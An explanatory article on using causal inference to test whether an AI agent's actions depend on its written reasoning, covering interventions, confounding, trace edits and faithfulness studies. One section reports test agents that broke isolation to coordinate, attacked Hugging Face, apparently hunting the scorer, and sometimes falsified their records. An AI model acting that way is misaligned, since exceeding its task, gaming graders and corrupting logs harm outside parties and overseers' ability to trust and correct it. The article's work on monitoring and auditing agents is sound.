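# Using causal inference to judge whether an AI agent's action depended on its reasoning

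## What it means for an action to depend on a reasoning step

An AI agent is a language model that acts on an environment by calling tools, sending messages, editing files or making moves in a game. Before acting, most agents write out some reasoning in ordinary sentences, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. People who supervise agents usually treat this text as the explanation of what the agent does next. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, offers a way to test that assumption. An experimenter changes a sentence in the trace, keeps the relevant conditions fixed, and checks whether the action changes.

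Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a small repair and mentions a release in ten minutes. The agent writes "time is short", then "the change is small, so I will commit without running the tests", and commits the code untested. The agent may have skipped the tests because time was short, as a supervisor reading the log would probably conclude. But the user's message about the release was also in the model's context, and the agent might have skipped the tests whatever it wrote in between.

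*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) distinguishes between a reasoning trace that carries out computation the next action needs, one that records notes for later decisions, and one that describes a decision without causing it. The wording could be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

### How an agent writes and acts

A language model does one thing over and over. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling routine draws one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The user's request, the trace and the action all sit in this one growing text. The action is simply a stretch of it that the surrounding software recognises as a command and carries out, after which the result, such as an error message or the contents of a file, joins the text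 as well. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgement, accordingly treats the reasoning and the answer as a single sequence. If x is the prompt and z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the tokens that follow, the probability of the whole output is

P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

Every factor is conditioned on all the earlier text. When the coding agent is about to commit, the model can use "time is short", the user's mention of the release, both or neither.

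Because tokens are sampled at random, the same prompt can yield different traces and actions on different runs, except under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. We therefore define dependence in terms of probabilities. An action depends causally on a step if changing the step from outside would change the action or its probability.

### The trace as a structural causal model

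"From outside" needs a precise meaning, and structural causal models provide one. In the definition that Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give, such a model has four parts: the variables of interest, background variables that supply the randomness, a function that sets each variable of interest from its direct causes and its own background variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For an agent, let Q be the prompt, S₁ to Sₙ the reasoning steps (usually one sentence each) and A the action. Then

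Sᵢ := fᵢ(Q, S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ)

A := g(Q, S₁, …, Sₙ, U_A)

where the U's are the sampling routine's independent random draws. The sign := marks an assignment. As Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, point out, nobody may solve these equations backwards as in algebra: the step goes into the action and the action does not go into the step. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, sets up nearly the same equations for auditing agents, except that the noise there is a term added to each step. Putting the noise inside the function suits text better, since one cannot add a random number to a sentence.

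The equations correspond to a graph in which the prompt and each reasoning step have arrows to everything that comes after them, because the model reads all the earlier text. In the coding example, the user's message has arrows to "time is short", to the plan to commit untested, and to the commit itself. "Time is short" has arrows to the plan and the commit. The graph would have these arrows whether or not "time is short" affected the commit, because an arrow means only that a function takes the variable as an input, and the function's output may not depend on that input.

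An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value x and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised this by replacing the equation that determined the variable with one that just states its value, and removing all arrows into the variable from the graph. This is unusually easy to do with an agent. The experimenter overwrites "time is short" with "there is plenty of time" and has the same model, with the same weights, continue from there. The user's message no longer determines that sentence, though it can still affect everything else.

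When a model runs, its conditional distribution is the mechanism that generates its text. If an experimenter fixes every word before the action, the probability the model then computes for the action is therefore an interventional probability, whoever wrote the words. *CausalFlip* calls chain of thought "essentially correlational" because each step comes from a conditional distribution. That is a fair criticism of how a model learned to write its steps, from patterns in training text, but it does not apply to the running model. Difficulties start when the experimenter fixes one sentence and lets the rest vary, or has only old logs.

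Not every edit counts as a clean intervention. The encyclopedia lists four conditions, due to the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, and each has a counterpart here:

- The intervention alone must determine the variable. An overwritten sentence meets this condition; a request to the agent to "feel less hurried" does not.
- The intervention must not reach the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable, as when patients recover because they received a pill, whatever was in it. A replacement sentence in a foreign style could alter the agent's behaviour through its oddness, with its content playing no part.
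- Nothing that affects the outcome by another route may also decide when the intervention takes place. An experimenter who writes "time is short" only into urgent tasks brings the old correlation back in.
- The other causes of the outcome must keep their values, which here means the same prompt, tools and sampling settings.

### Three kinds of question about the untested commit

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels, called association, intervention and counterfactuals.

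An association question is about what seeing one thing implies about another. A supervisor with a thousand logs can estimate P(skip | "time is short") by counting how often the agent skipped the tests in runs that contain "time is short". The estimate may be useful for forecasting, but it does not isolate the sentence's effect, because a deadline in the prompt makes both the sentence and the skipping more likely. Such a common cause is called a confounder. In the encyclopedia's example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's dial and also brings a storm, so the dial predicts the storm, but turning the dial by hand does not affect the weather.

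An intervention question is about the effect of an action. For example, P(skip | do("time is short")) is the probability that the agent skips the tests when an experimenter writes "time is short" into its reasoning. To answer the question, the experimenter writes the sentence into some traces, regardless of whether the agent would have produced it, writes something else into others, and compares how often the agent skips the tests.

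A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened. Suppose an agent wrote "time is short" and skipped the tests. Would it have run them if it had not written that sentence? Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. In this example, x′ is the written sentence, y′ is the skipped tests, x is a trace without the sentence, and y is a run in which the agent runs the tests.

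The levels form a hierarchy because answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Logs of ordinary runs, however many, are not enough by themselves to answer the intervention question. An experiment showing that the sentence raises the rate of skipping on average does not show whether it caused the agent to skip in this particular run. Pearl illustrates this with a drug trial, where nobody can go back and withhold the drug from the treated patients to see how they would have done without it.

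Woodward builds his account of explanation on the same foundation, and it gives the supervisor's "because" a definite meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* says that an explanation of this kind answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the outcome would change under interventions on the factors it cites. The entry gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Such pills prevent pregnancy in other people, but they don't explain his case, since he would not have become pregnant without them. Similarly, "Time is short" could be true, sensible and present in the log without explaining why the agent skipped the tests, if the agent would have skipped them anyway. The account also allows a dependence to hold over a limited range, like Hooke's law, which describes a spring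 correctly until it is stretched too far. A reasoning step may therefore affect whether an undecided agent runs the tests but have no effect on an agent whose instructions forbid testing.

### Justifying, predicting and depending

It is easy to confuse the claims that "time is short" justifies skipping the tests, that it predicts skipping them, and that the skipping depends on it. A person can judge by reading whether the sentence is a good reason to skip the tests. Testing prediction requires counting how often the agent skips them in runs with and without the sentence. Testing dependence requires an intervention, such as removing the sentence and checking whether the agent still skips the tests. Recent experiments with agents show that one of these claims can be true when another is false.

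An agent can have a good reason in its context and still often fail to act on it. Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked log files and never touch a locked one. Background events flip the locks. The agent sees which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work out the current state from the history. In one test, they placed a correct table of every file's lock state immediately before the command. One of their two models, Qwen3-8B, still targeted a locked file in 32% of the moves and deletions it attempted, compared with 6% when it had its own reasoning in context.

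An action can also depend on a conclusion that the agent's own history doesn't justify. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that were identical except that a certain file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. They then gave the agent in the locked history the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one. With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the transplanted reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The same reasoning led to about as many moves in the unlocked history, where the models moved the file in 45 and 41 pairs respectively.

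Prediction is different from both. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, asked it about the state of the grid, and separately forced it to name a move. The answers about the grid improved forecasts of when a good choice of move would soon turn bad. But the preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of the answers changed along with it only 14 times. In three failures that the researchers examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway.

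### The four choices that define a test

The question "Does the action depend on the step?" doesn't specify enough for an experiment. The experimenter must choose which step to change and how to change it. They could delete the step or replace it with a paraphrase, a contradiction, or another step the model could have written at that point. They must also decide whether to keep the text that came after the step, delete it, or have the model regenerate it. Finally, they must choose an outcome to measure and a set of runs to measure it over.

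The coding agent example, worked through with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on these decisions. Suppose that after "time is short" the agent always writes a plan, either to skip the tests or to run them. It then skips the tests 95% of the time if it planned to skip them and 5% of the time if it planned to run them, regardless of what comes earlier in the trace. The chance that it plans to skip is 90% after "time is short" or a paraphrase of it, 80% if the sentence is absent (the user's deadline is still in the prompt), 40% after "the test suite takes a minute", and 30% after "there is plenty of time". If the model regenerates the later text, the probability of skipping after "there is plenty of time" is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. The column for cut-off text needs separate invented figures because the agent must act at once without writing a plan.

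| In place of "time is short" | Later text kept | Later text cut off | Later text regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence itself | 95% | 70% | 86% |
| "There isn't much time" | 95% | 70% | 86% |
| Nothing | 95% | 65% | 77% |
| "The test suite takes a minute" | 95% | 35% | 41% |
| "There is plenty of time" | 95% | 15% | 32% |

Three auditors can study the same agent without making a mistake and still reach different conclusions about whether its action depended on a particular sentence. The first changes the sentence but keeps the text after it, and finds no dependence because that text already contains the plan to skip, which is enough to produce the action. The second deletes the sentence, regenerates the rest, and finds an effect of nine percentage points. The third contradicts the sentence, regenerates the rest, and finds an effect of 54 percentage points.

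The results of real experiments depend just as much on which step is chosen. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of a model's answer at the end of each reasoning step. They found that reasoning typically crosses a boundary, often within a single step, after which the remaining steps don't change the final answer's probability. An experimenter who picks a sentence after that boundary will find no dependence, and would be wrong to extend that finding to the whole trace. Okcu and colleagues found that their grid agent settled more gradually, and in the median case its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the trace.

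The size of the step matters as well as its position. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the agent's move changed in just one pair, but transplanting the whole trace redirected the agent in about 40% of pairs. They infer that the action follows the trace's conclusions and plan. If so, the lock statements may well have influenced the plan as the agent wrote it, but editing them in the finished trace can't show that because the plan stays the same. This edit is a real-agent example of the "later text kept" column of the table.

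Under the usual definition, as Ganguly and colleagues state it, X has a causal effect on Y if two values of X give different distributions of Y when someone sets X to each in turn. One replacement that changes the action therefore establishes dependence, whereas one that leaves it unchanged shows only that those two texts are equivalent for this purpose. A paraphrase should not change the action, and a test that uses only paraphrases measures how sensitive the agent is to wording. Deleting the sentence tests what it adds to a context that may already contain the same information. Replacing it with a contradiction tests something stronger, whether the agent would follow the opposite thought. The most natural comparison for the supervisor's question may be a different thought that the agent could easily have had, as in the fourth row of the table.

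The paths that stay open in the causal graph depend on how the text after the changed step is handled. Regenerating that text gives the total effect, including every later consequence of the change. Keeping it gives only the effect that does not pass through it. Removing it shows what the agent would do if it had to act at once. Khanzadeh's audit inverted the logic of the first step in traces from a GPT-4o-based agent and regenerated the rest. The final answer stayed practically the same in about 77% of the 30 traces. Often the contradiction was noted in the regenerated steps, which then returned to the original line of reasoning. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was inessential and that the answers came from the model's existing knowledge.

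Thirty traces is a small sample, and the conclusion is broader than the test supports. The results show only that inverting one opening step did not change the agent's final answer on most of those questions. If the model corrected the inverted step later in its written reasoning, the answer may have depended heavily on the sentences that made the correction.

The choice of outcome can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In the file-system experiment, giving Qwen3-8B the correct lock table lowered the share of its attempted moves and deletions that hit a locked file from 49% to 32%. But the agent also attempted more of them, 101 instead of 43, so the number of violations over the same 400 prompts rose from 21 to 32. The choice of measure can also determine whether a trend is statistically significant. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether answers depend more on the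 trace in languages with less training data. On knowledge questions, the trend was significant under all three outcome measures when the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it. When they replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, the trend was significant under only one measure, the change in the answer's log probability. A measure can also miss an effect entirely. In the table above, deleting "time is short" lowers the probability of skipping by nine points but leaves skipping the more likely action, so a test that records only the most likely action will not detect the change.

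Okcu and colleagues used as their outcome the move the agent names when forced to choose immediately. They appended a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. When the move the agent would eventually make had a probability below 70% at that point, the forced choice always switched to the suggested move. When the probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases, which indicates roughly how often any added text would change it. The effects are large, but this outcome excludes later reasoning. If the agent had continued writing, it might have argued itself back to its first choice, as Khanzadeh's agent often did.

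The measured effect also depends on which runs are included. Suppose the user had not mentioned a release, and nothing else in the prompt suggested that "time is short". Suppose the agent plans to skip the tests 80% of the time with that sentence in its reasoning and 10% of the time without it. Deleting the sentence and regenerating would then lower the probability of skipping from 77% to 14%, a drop of 63 points, compared with nine for the prompt with the deadline. The average drop over a mixture of such prompts could be almost anywhere between nine and 63 points, depending on how many mention a deadline.

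Published tests of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action, combine these choices in different ways under one name. *CASE* (2026) reports four scores. Three come from replacing the entire trace with filler, making the model answer before it has seen all its reasoning, and changing the reasoning while keeping the question. The fourth comes from changing the question while keeping the reasoning, so it measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, changes the factor in the prompt that the trace described as decisive, rather than the trace itself, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts as the trace implies. This tests whether the trace correctly describes how the prompt affects the model's behaviour. An agent could pass even if its action did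 not depend on the trace, because the trace could accurately describe a decision that the model had reached by other means.

To be checkable, a claim of dependence therefore has to specify the comparison. For the coding agent, the claim might be that, with this prompt and these sampling settings, replacing "time is short" with "there is plenty of time" and regenerating everything after it lowers the probability of committing untested code from 86% to 32%.

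## What reading and correlation can show

People usually explain why an agent acted without running an experiment. They read the trace, count how often particular sentences precede particular actions, or inspect numbers from inside the model as it runs. These methods don't alter the run, so they take little effort. A supervisor can apply them to thousands of old logs, including logs from models that nobody can run any more. They are good for finding out what an agent wrote and forecasting what it will do, but much less reliable for determining what its action depended on.

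### Reading the trace

Reading the agent's reasoning is the quickest way to get a hypothesis about why it acted. A supervisor who sees "time is short" just before an untested commit knows which explanation to test first. Reading can also answer questions about the text itself, such as whether the agent ever mentioned the tests.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 people could tell which sentences in a reasoning trace mattered. They used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. To find the dependencies, they removed one sentence at a time, kept all the others, and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not account for a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new target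 sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a dependence and 8 or more as none, and left out the cases in between.

The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when removed. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin. They identified the sentence that mattered 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question made a measurable difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

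One of the questions suggests why the task is so hard. In it, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the target. A reader looking for the source of the number would instead pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model can get the number from the prompt if that sentence is missing.

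The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title. Levy and colleagues measured how removing a sentence directly affected a later one, with the text in between kept, and counted even a change in the flow of the prose as an effect. They did not measure whether a removal changed the final answer, and people may be better at judging what an agent's action depended on. Readers' accuracy also ranged from 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is below chance. Still, these readers had the removal test explained to them, a hint on every question and a cash bonus for doing well, none of which a supervisor skimming a log has.

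Supervisors increasingly delegate the reading to other language models. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three models from 2025 as judges of reasoning. They took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model then replaced one middle step in each with a plausible rewrite that did not follow from the step before. When the judges saw only the step in question and the text before it, they caught 82.7% to 94.7% of the bad steps but also rejected 10.4% to 29.6% of the good ones. When they saw the whole solution, they identified the altered step in only 55.8% to 68.0% of cases and reported an error in 40.4% to 54.9% of the solutions that had none.

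When errors are rare, false alarms at that rate can make most flags wrong. The best judge on whole solutions, o4-mini, flagged 94.2% of the altered ones and 40.4% of the intact ones. If one trace in ten contained such a break, only about one flag in five would be right. The judges were also poor at detecting gaps. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, they still scored the completeness of the reasoning at about 3 out of 4, against an average of 2.17 from a model that had access to the missing steps.

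Newer models may do better on all of this, but that would not settle the supervisor's question. Mittal and Arike use "causality" to mean that a step follows logically from the earlier ones. The previous section called this justification, and even a perfect judge of justification could not determine whether the action depended on the step.

### Counting sentences and actions

Counting takes the reader's judgement out of the matter and brings in confounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a coding agent's prompts are urgent and half are routine. In urgent runs the agent writes "time is short" 90% of the time and skips the tests 80% of the time, whether or not it wrote the sentence. In routine runs the figures are 10% and 20%. A thousand runs would look like this:

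| Prompts | Runs with "time is short" | Skipped the tests | Runs without it | Skipped the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (500) | 450 | 360 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Routine (500) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

The agent skips the tests in 74% of runs with the sentence and 26% of runs without it. Yet if an experimenter wrote "time is short" into every trace, the agent would skip them half the time, and it would also skip them half the time if the experimenter removed the sentence everywhere. The association is 48 percentage points and the effect is zero. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the two kinds of prompt. With u standing for urgent or routine,

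P(skip | sentence) = Σᵤ P(skip | sentence, u) × P(u | sentence) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(skip | do(sentence)) = Σᵤ P(skip | sentence, u) × P(u) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

Seeing the sentence makes it likely that the prompt was urgent, so urgent prompts have a weight of 0.9 in the first line. Inserting the sentence from outside doesn't change the mix of prompts, so half are still urgent.

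Predicting skipped tests whenever "time is short" appears, and completed tests otherwise, is still right 74% of the time, so the sentence could be a good trigger for human review. But training the agent never to write it would not make the agent run more tests. Other sentences can predict an outcome even better without affecting it. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" is an excellent predictor of the answer "no", even when the earlier text has already settled the answer.

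Confounding can also make an effect appear reversed. Suppose the same agent writes "a bug here would be costly" in 90% of urgent runs and 10% of routine ones, and that half of all runs are urgent. Suppose also that writing the sentence makes the agent more careful, lowering skipping from 80% to 50% in urgent runs and from 20% to 10% in routine ones. Across all runs, the skipping rate would still be 46% with the sentence and 26% without it. A supervisor who relied on these totals would wrongly conclude that the sentence made the agent less careful.

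The supervisor can remove the false association by comparing urgent runs only with urgent runs and routine runs only with routine runs, as the rows of the table do. This works here because urgency is the only common cause and the table records it without error. Real logs have no such column. If the supervisor sorts the prompts with a classifier that labels 80% of each kind correctly, much of the false association remains. Among prompts labelled urgent, the agent skips the tests in 78% of runs with the sentence and 38% of runs without it. Among prompts labelled routine, the figures are 62% and 22%. Both gaps are 40 percentage points, even though the sentence has no effect on whether the agent skips the tests.

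### Attention, saliency and probes

People with access to the model's internals can look for the explanation there. Attention weights come from the operation by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each position the model computes a weight for every token so far,

αⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d),

where q is a vector for the current position, kⱼ is a vector for token j, and d is the number of entries in each. It then adds up a third set of vectors, one per token, in those proportions. The weights are positive and sum to one, so it is tempting to read them as shares of responsibility. If a third of the weight falls on "time is short" as the agent starts to write the commit command, the sentence looks important. But a model computes many such sets of weights in every layer, and they disagree. By the later layers, the vectors at "time is short" also carry information from the user's message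 before it. And a large weight on a vector that has no bearing on the choice changes nothing.

Saliency scores are usually computed from the gradient of the action's log probability with respect to the vector that represents each input token. This gradient measures how much a tiny change in the vector would raise or lower the probability. One backward pass through the network scores every token in the trace. Saliency is closer to an intervention than attention is, but the change is infinitely small and doesn't correspond to any edit of a sentence. The scores can also mislead when the agent is already confident. In a choice between two actions, the slope of the probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided agent and less than 0.05 for one that gives an action 95% probability. A sentence that raised the probability to 95% can therefore get a low score.

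A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal values. For the coding agent, a researcher would record the vector h at the end of the reasoning in many runs, note whether the agent then skipped the tests, and fit a formula such as P(skip) = σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the formula predicts well on new runs, the internal values contain information about the coming action. In the example above, a probe that detected only the prompt's urgency would be right 80% of the time and would seem to detect the agent's decision.

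Researchers argued about all three methods before agents wrote long traces. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that they could often swap a text classifier's attention weights for very different ones and get almost the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that weights constructed afterwards for a single input are not weights a model would learn, and that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one expects of an explanation. Also in 2019, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights to zero and found that a weight's size was a noisy guide to whether the decision would flip. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished explanations that people find plausible from those that match how the model reached its output, a distinction much of the field now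 uses. Researchers still commonly use attention maps to form hypotheses, which they test by blocking the attention, as Serrano and Smith did.

Saliency maps can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps showed the outlines of the image but very little about the model.

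Researchers disagreed about what a probe's high accuracy means. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) trained probes on arbitrary labels assigned to words at random. Powerful probes learned these labels well too, so part of their accuracy came from their own capacity to learn. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), erased the information that probes could decode. How easily a probe could find a property did not predict how much the model's output suffered when that property was removed, so a model's behavior need not depend on information that a probe can decode. Researchers have since used probes as monitors that need little compute, a task that requires only prediction.

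### When a correlation is good evidence

None of this makes every correlation worthless. In one situation a plain comparison of runs is as good as an experiment. Suppose someone runs the coding agent many times and keeps the runs whose text is identical, word for word, up to a certain point. Some of them continue with "time is short" and others with something else. The model's internal state at that point is a function of the text so far, so these runs share it as well, and no hidden decision can tell them apart. In the notation of the structural causal model, Sᵢ now varies only through the random draw Uᵢ, which is independent of the later draws, and therefore

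P(A | Sᵢ = s, same preceding text) = P(A | do(Sᵢ = s), same preceding text).

When runs share the same text up to some point, the sampler randomises what the agent writes next, much as a coin toss assigns treatment in a drug trial. Comparing runs where it writes "time is short" to runs where it doesn't gives the total effect of writing that sentence rather than whatever else the agent would have written there, provided that the analyst counts every run, including any that crashed. Such data are hard to get because two runs from ordinary use almost never have the same text for long after the prompt. If the agent always writes the same sentence at that point, there is nothing to compare it with.

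An association that holds across very different prompts is weaker evidence, but it narrows the alternatives. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made a similar argument about smoking in 1959. If smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because of some hidden trait, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. In the coding example, runs with "time is short" skip tests at 2.8 times the rate of runs without it, and urgent prompts are nine times as common among them, so urgency is strong enough to explain the association. If the gap had stayed at 48 points within both urgent and routine prompts, and across different users and codebases, the supervisor could have ruled urgency out. Any other common cause would have to accompany the sentence in all those settings.

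Earlier parts of the trace can confound the correlation between a stated reason and an action. For example, concluding "this change is trivial" may lead an agent both to write "time is short" and to skip the tests, whoever the user is and whatever the task. Holding the preceding text fixed removes this confounding, but varying the prompts does not.

### The motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

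METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by three outside investigators, had to rely almost entirely on reading. The incident it covered took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents, each isolated from the others, on computer-security tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work, than for solutions to copy.

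The main evidence is a set of labels from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators had tag the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An agent could have several tags. Sol tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. When it had to name one primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR cautions that the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, that they thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate, and that they had noticed Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

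Some of the surrounding facts fit the conclusion. Many agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one. One of the main coordinating agents seemed to lose interest in the attack when the others failed to find a connection to the systems used in its task. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and it may have run out of budget. Overall activity on the attack fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack had produced little that was useful against the scorer. But a large share of the agents also stopped running at about that time, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

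The 97% figure also lacks a comparison group. All 100 agents had joined the attack, so the tags cannot show whether agents with an interest in the scorer were more likely to join than agents without one. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, which leaves few non-participants to compare them with. The board itself is also an obvious candidate for a confounder. It was full of talk about the scorer and, by that hour, about the attack. Reading it could have led agents both to write about the scorer and to join the attack, just as an urgent prompt produces both "time is short" and skipped tests.

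METR does not report using an intervention to test the motive. The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover what the agents would have done in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to cover that question and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

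The investigators could establish other findings by reading the transcripts alone. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and almost none wrote about alerting a human. These findings are only about what the transcripts contain, though even here the investigators had to allow for agents that had falsified parts of their own records. Testing the claim about motive requires a run in which the agent's reasoning is different. With a working copy of the model and a simulated target, an experimenter could restore an agent's context to the moment before it joined the attack, replace its hope of learning about the scorer with the conclusion that Hugging Face had no information about the scorer, and let it continue. If agents joined about as often after that change, their interest in the scorer would not explain why they joined, however many of them wrote about it.

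## Editing the written reasoning

The most direct way to test a reasoning step is to rewrite it and let the agent continue from there. The experimenter has to be able to edit the agent's reasoning but doesn't need access to the model's internals, unlike in activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values in one run with those from another. Anyone can edit the reasoning of a model whose weights are public, but outsiders usually can't edit that of a commercial model whose provider hides it.

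### From a saved run to a comparison

For the coding agent that wrote "time is short" and committed untested code, the experiment would go like this:

1. Choose a step and restore the run to the moment just before it, including the prompt, the earlier reasoning, the tool results and the files the agent was working on.
2. Write the replacement, such as "there is plenty of time".
3. Decide whether to keep, cut off or regenerate the text that came after the step.
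4. Let the model continue many times with its usual sampling settings, and record whether it skips the tests.
5. Restore the run again, put the original sentence back, let the model continue as many times as before, and compare the two rates.

The unedited runs have to restart from the same saved point as the edited ones. If the experimenter compared the edited runs with the original log instead, the difference would also include chance and any effect of restarting the model. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. In the invented figures used earlier, deleting "time is short" and regenerating the rest lowered the rate of skipping from 86% to 77%. The experimenter would need about 150 continuations of each kind for that gap to be twice its standard error, but only a handful to see the drop from 86% to 32% after "there is plenty of time".

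The experimenter must also decide whether the agent can gather new evidence after the edit. Suppose the agent reads that there is plenty of time, opens the project's bug list, finds a warning and runs the tests. The sentence affected the action, but only by leading the agent to new evidence. To test whether the agent's interpretation of the same evidence matters, the experimenter keeps every recorded tool call and result and changes only what the agent wrote about them. If yesterday's test log is in the context, "the log shows a healthy build" could become "the log is too old to rely on", and the agent would have to choose immediately between committing and testing. New evidence then can't explain a change in the action, but the experiment may miss an effect of the sentence on whether the agent looks for more evidence.

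### What each edit isolates

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, used four of the common edits: truncating the reasoning, paraphrasing it, inserting errors into it and replacing it with filler. Researchers who study agents also introduce contradictions and substitute reasoning from other runs.

| Edit | Example for the coding agent | What a changed action indicates |
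|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after "time is short" and make the agent act | The missing text would have affected the choice |
| Inserted error | Change "this touches the payment code" to "this touches only comments", then let the agent continue | The agent built on the error and did not repair it |
| Paraphrase | "There isn't much time" | The choice depends on wording |
| Filler | A row of dots as long as the reasoning | The choice needed the words, and extra room to compute was not enough |
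| Contradiction | "There is plenty of time" | The agent follows the opposite thought |
| Transplant | The reasoning from a run with no deadline | The agent follows the trace even where it conflicts with the prompt |

A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it acts, even if the text is meaningless filler. If filler such as dots worked as well as sentences, the benefit of reasoning would come from its length.

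Lanham and colleagues tested a large language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On three of the sets, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with filler gave no gain in accuracy over answering immediately, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so neither the extra computation nor the exact wording seemed to account for the benefit. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning. These results are from 2023, before developers commonly used reinforcement learning to train models to write long reasoning, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents, though the editing methods are still useful.

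Most edits put words into the trace that the model might never have written at that point (an off-policy edit), and the action may then change because the text is strange. Truncation avoids that problem but forces the agent to act earlier than it otherwise would.

### Reasoning that points to the wrong action

A trace that argues for the wrong action is a strong test, because the agent must follow either the text or its other evidence. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a driving agent trained with data from the carmaker Li Auto. The agent looks at a camera image of an underground car park, writes out its reasoning and then names a manoeuvre. The researchers kept the images the same but replaced the reasoning for each one with the same short trace, which described an exit sign on the right and concluded that the car should turn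 right. The agent's F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

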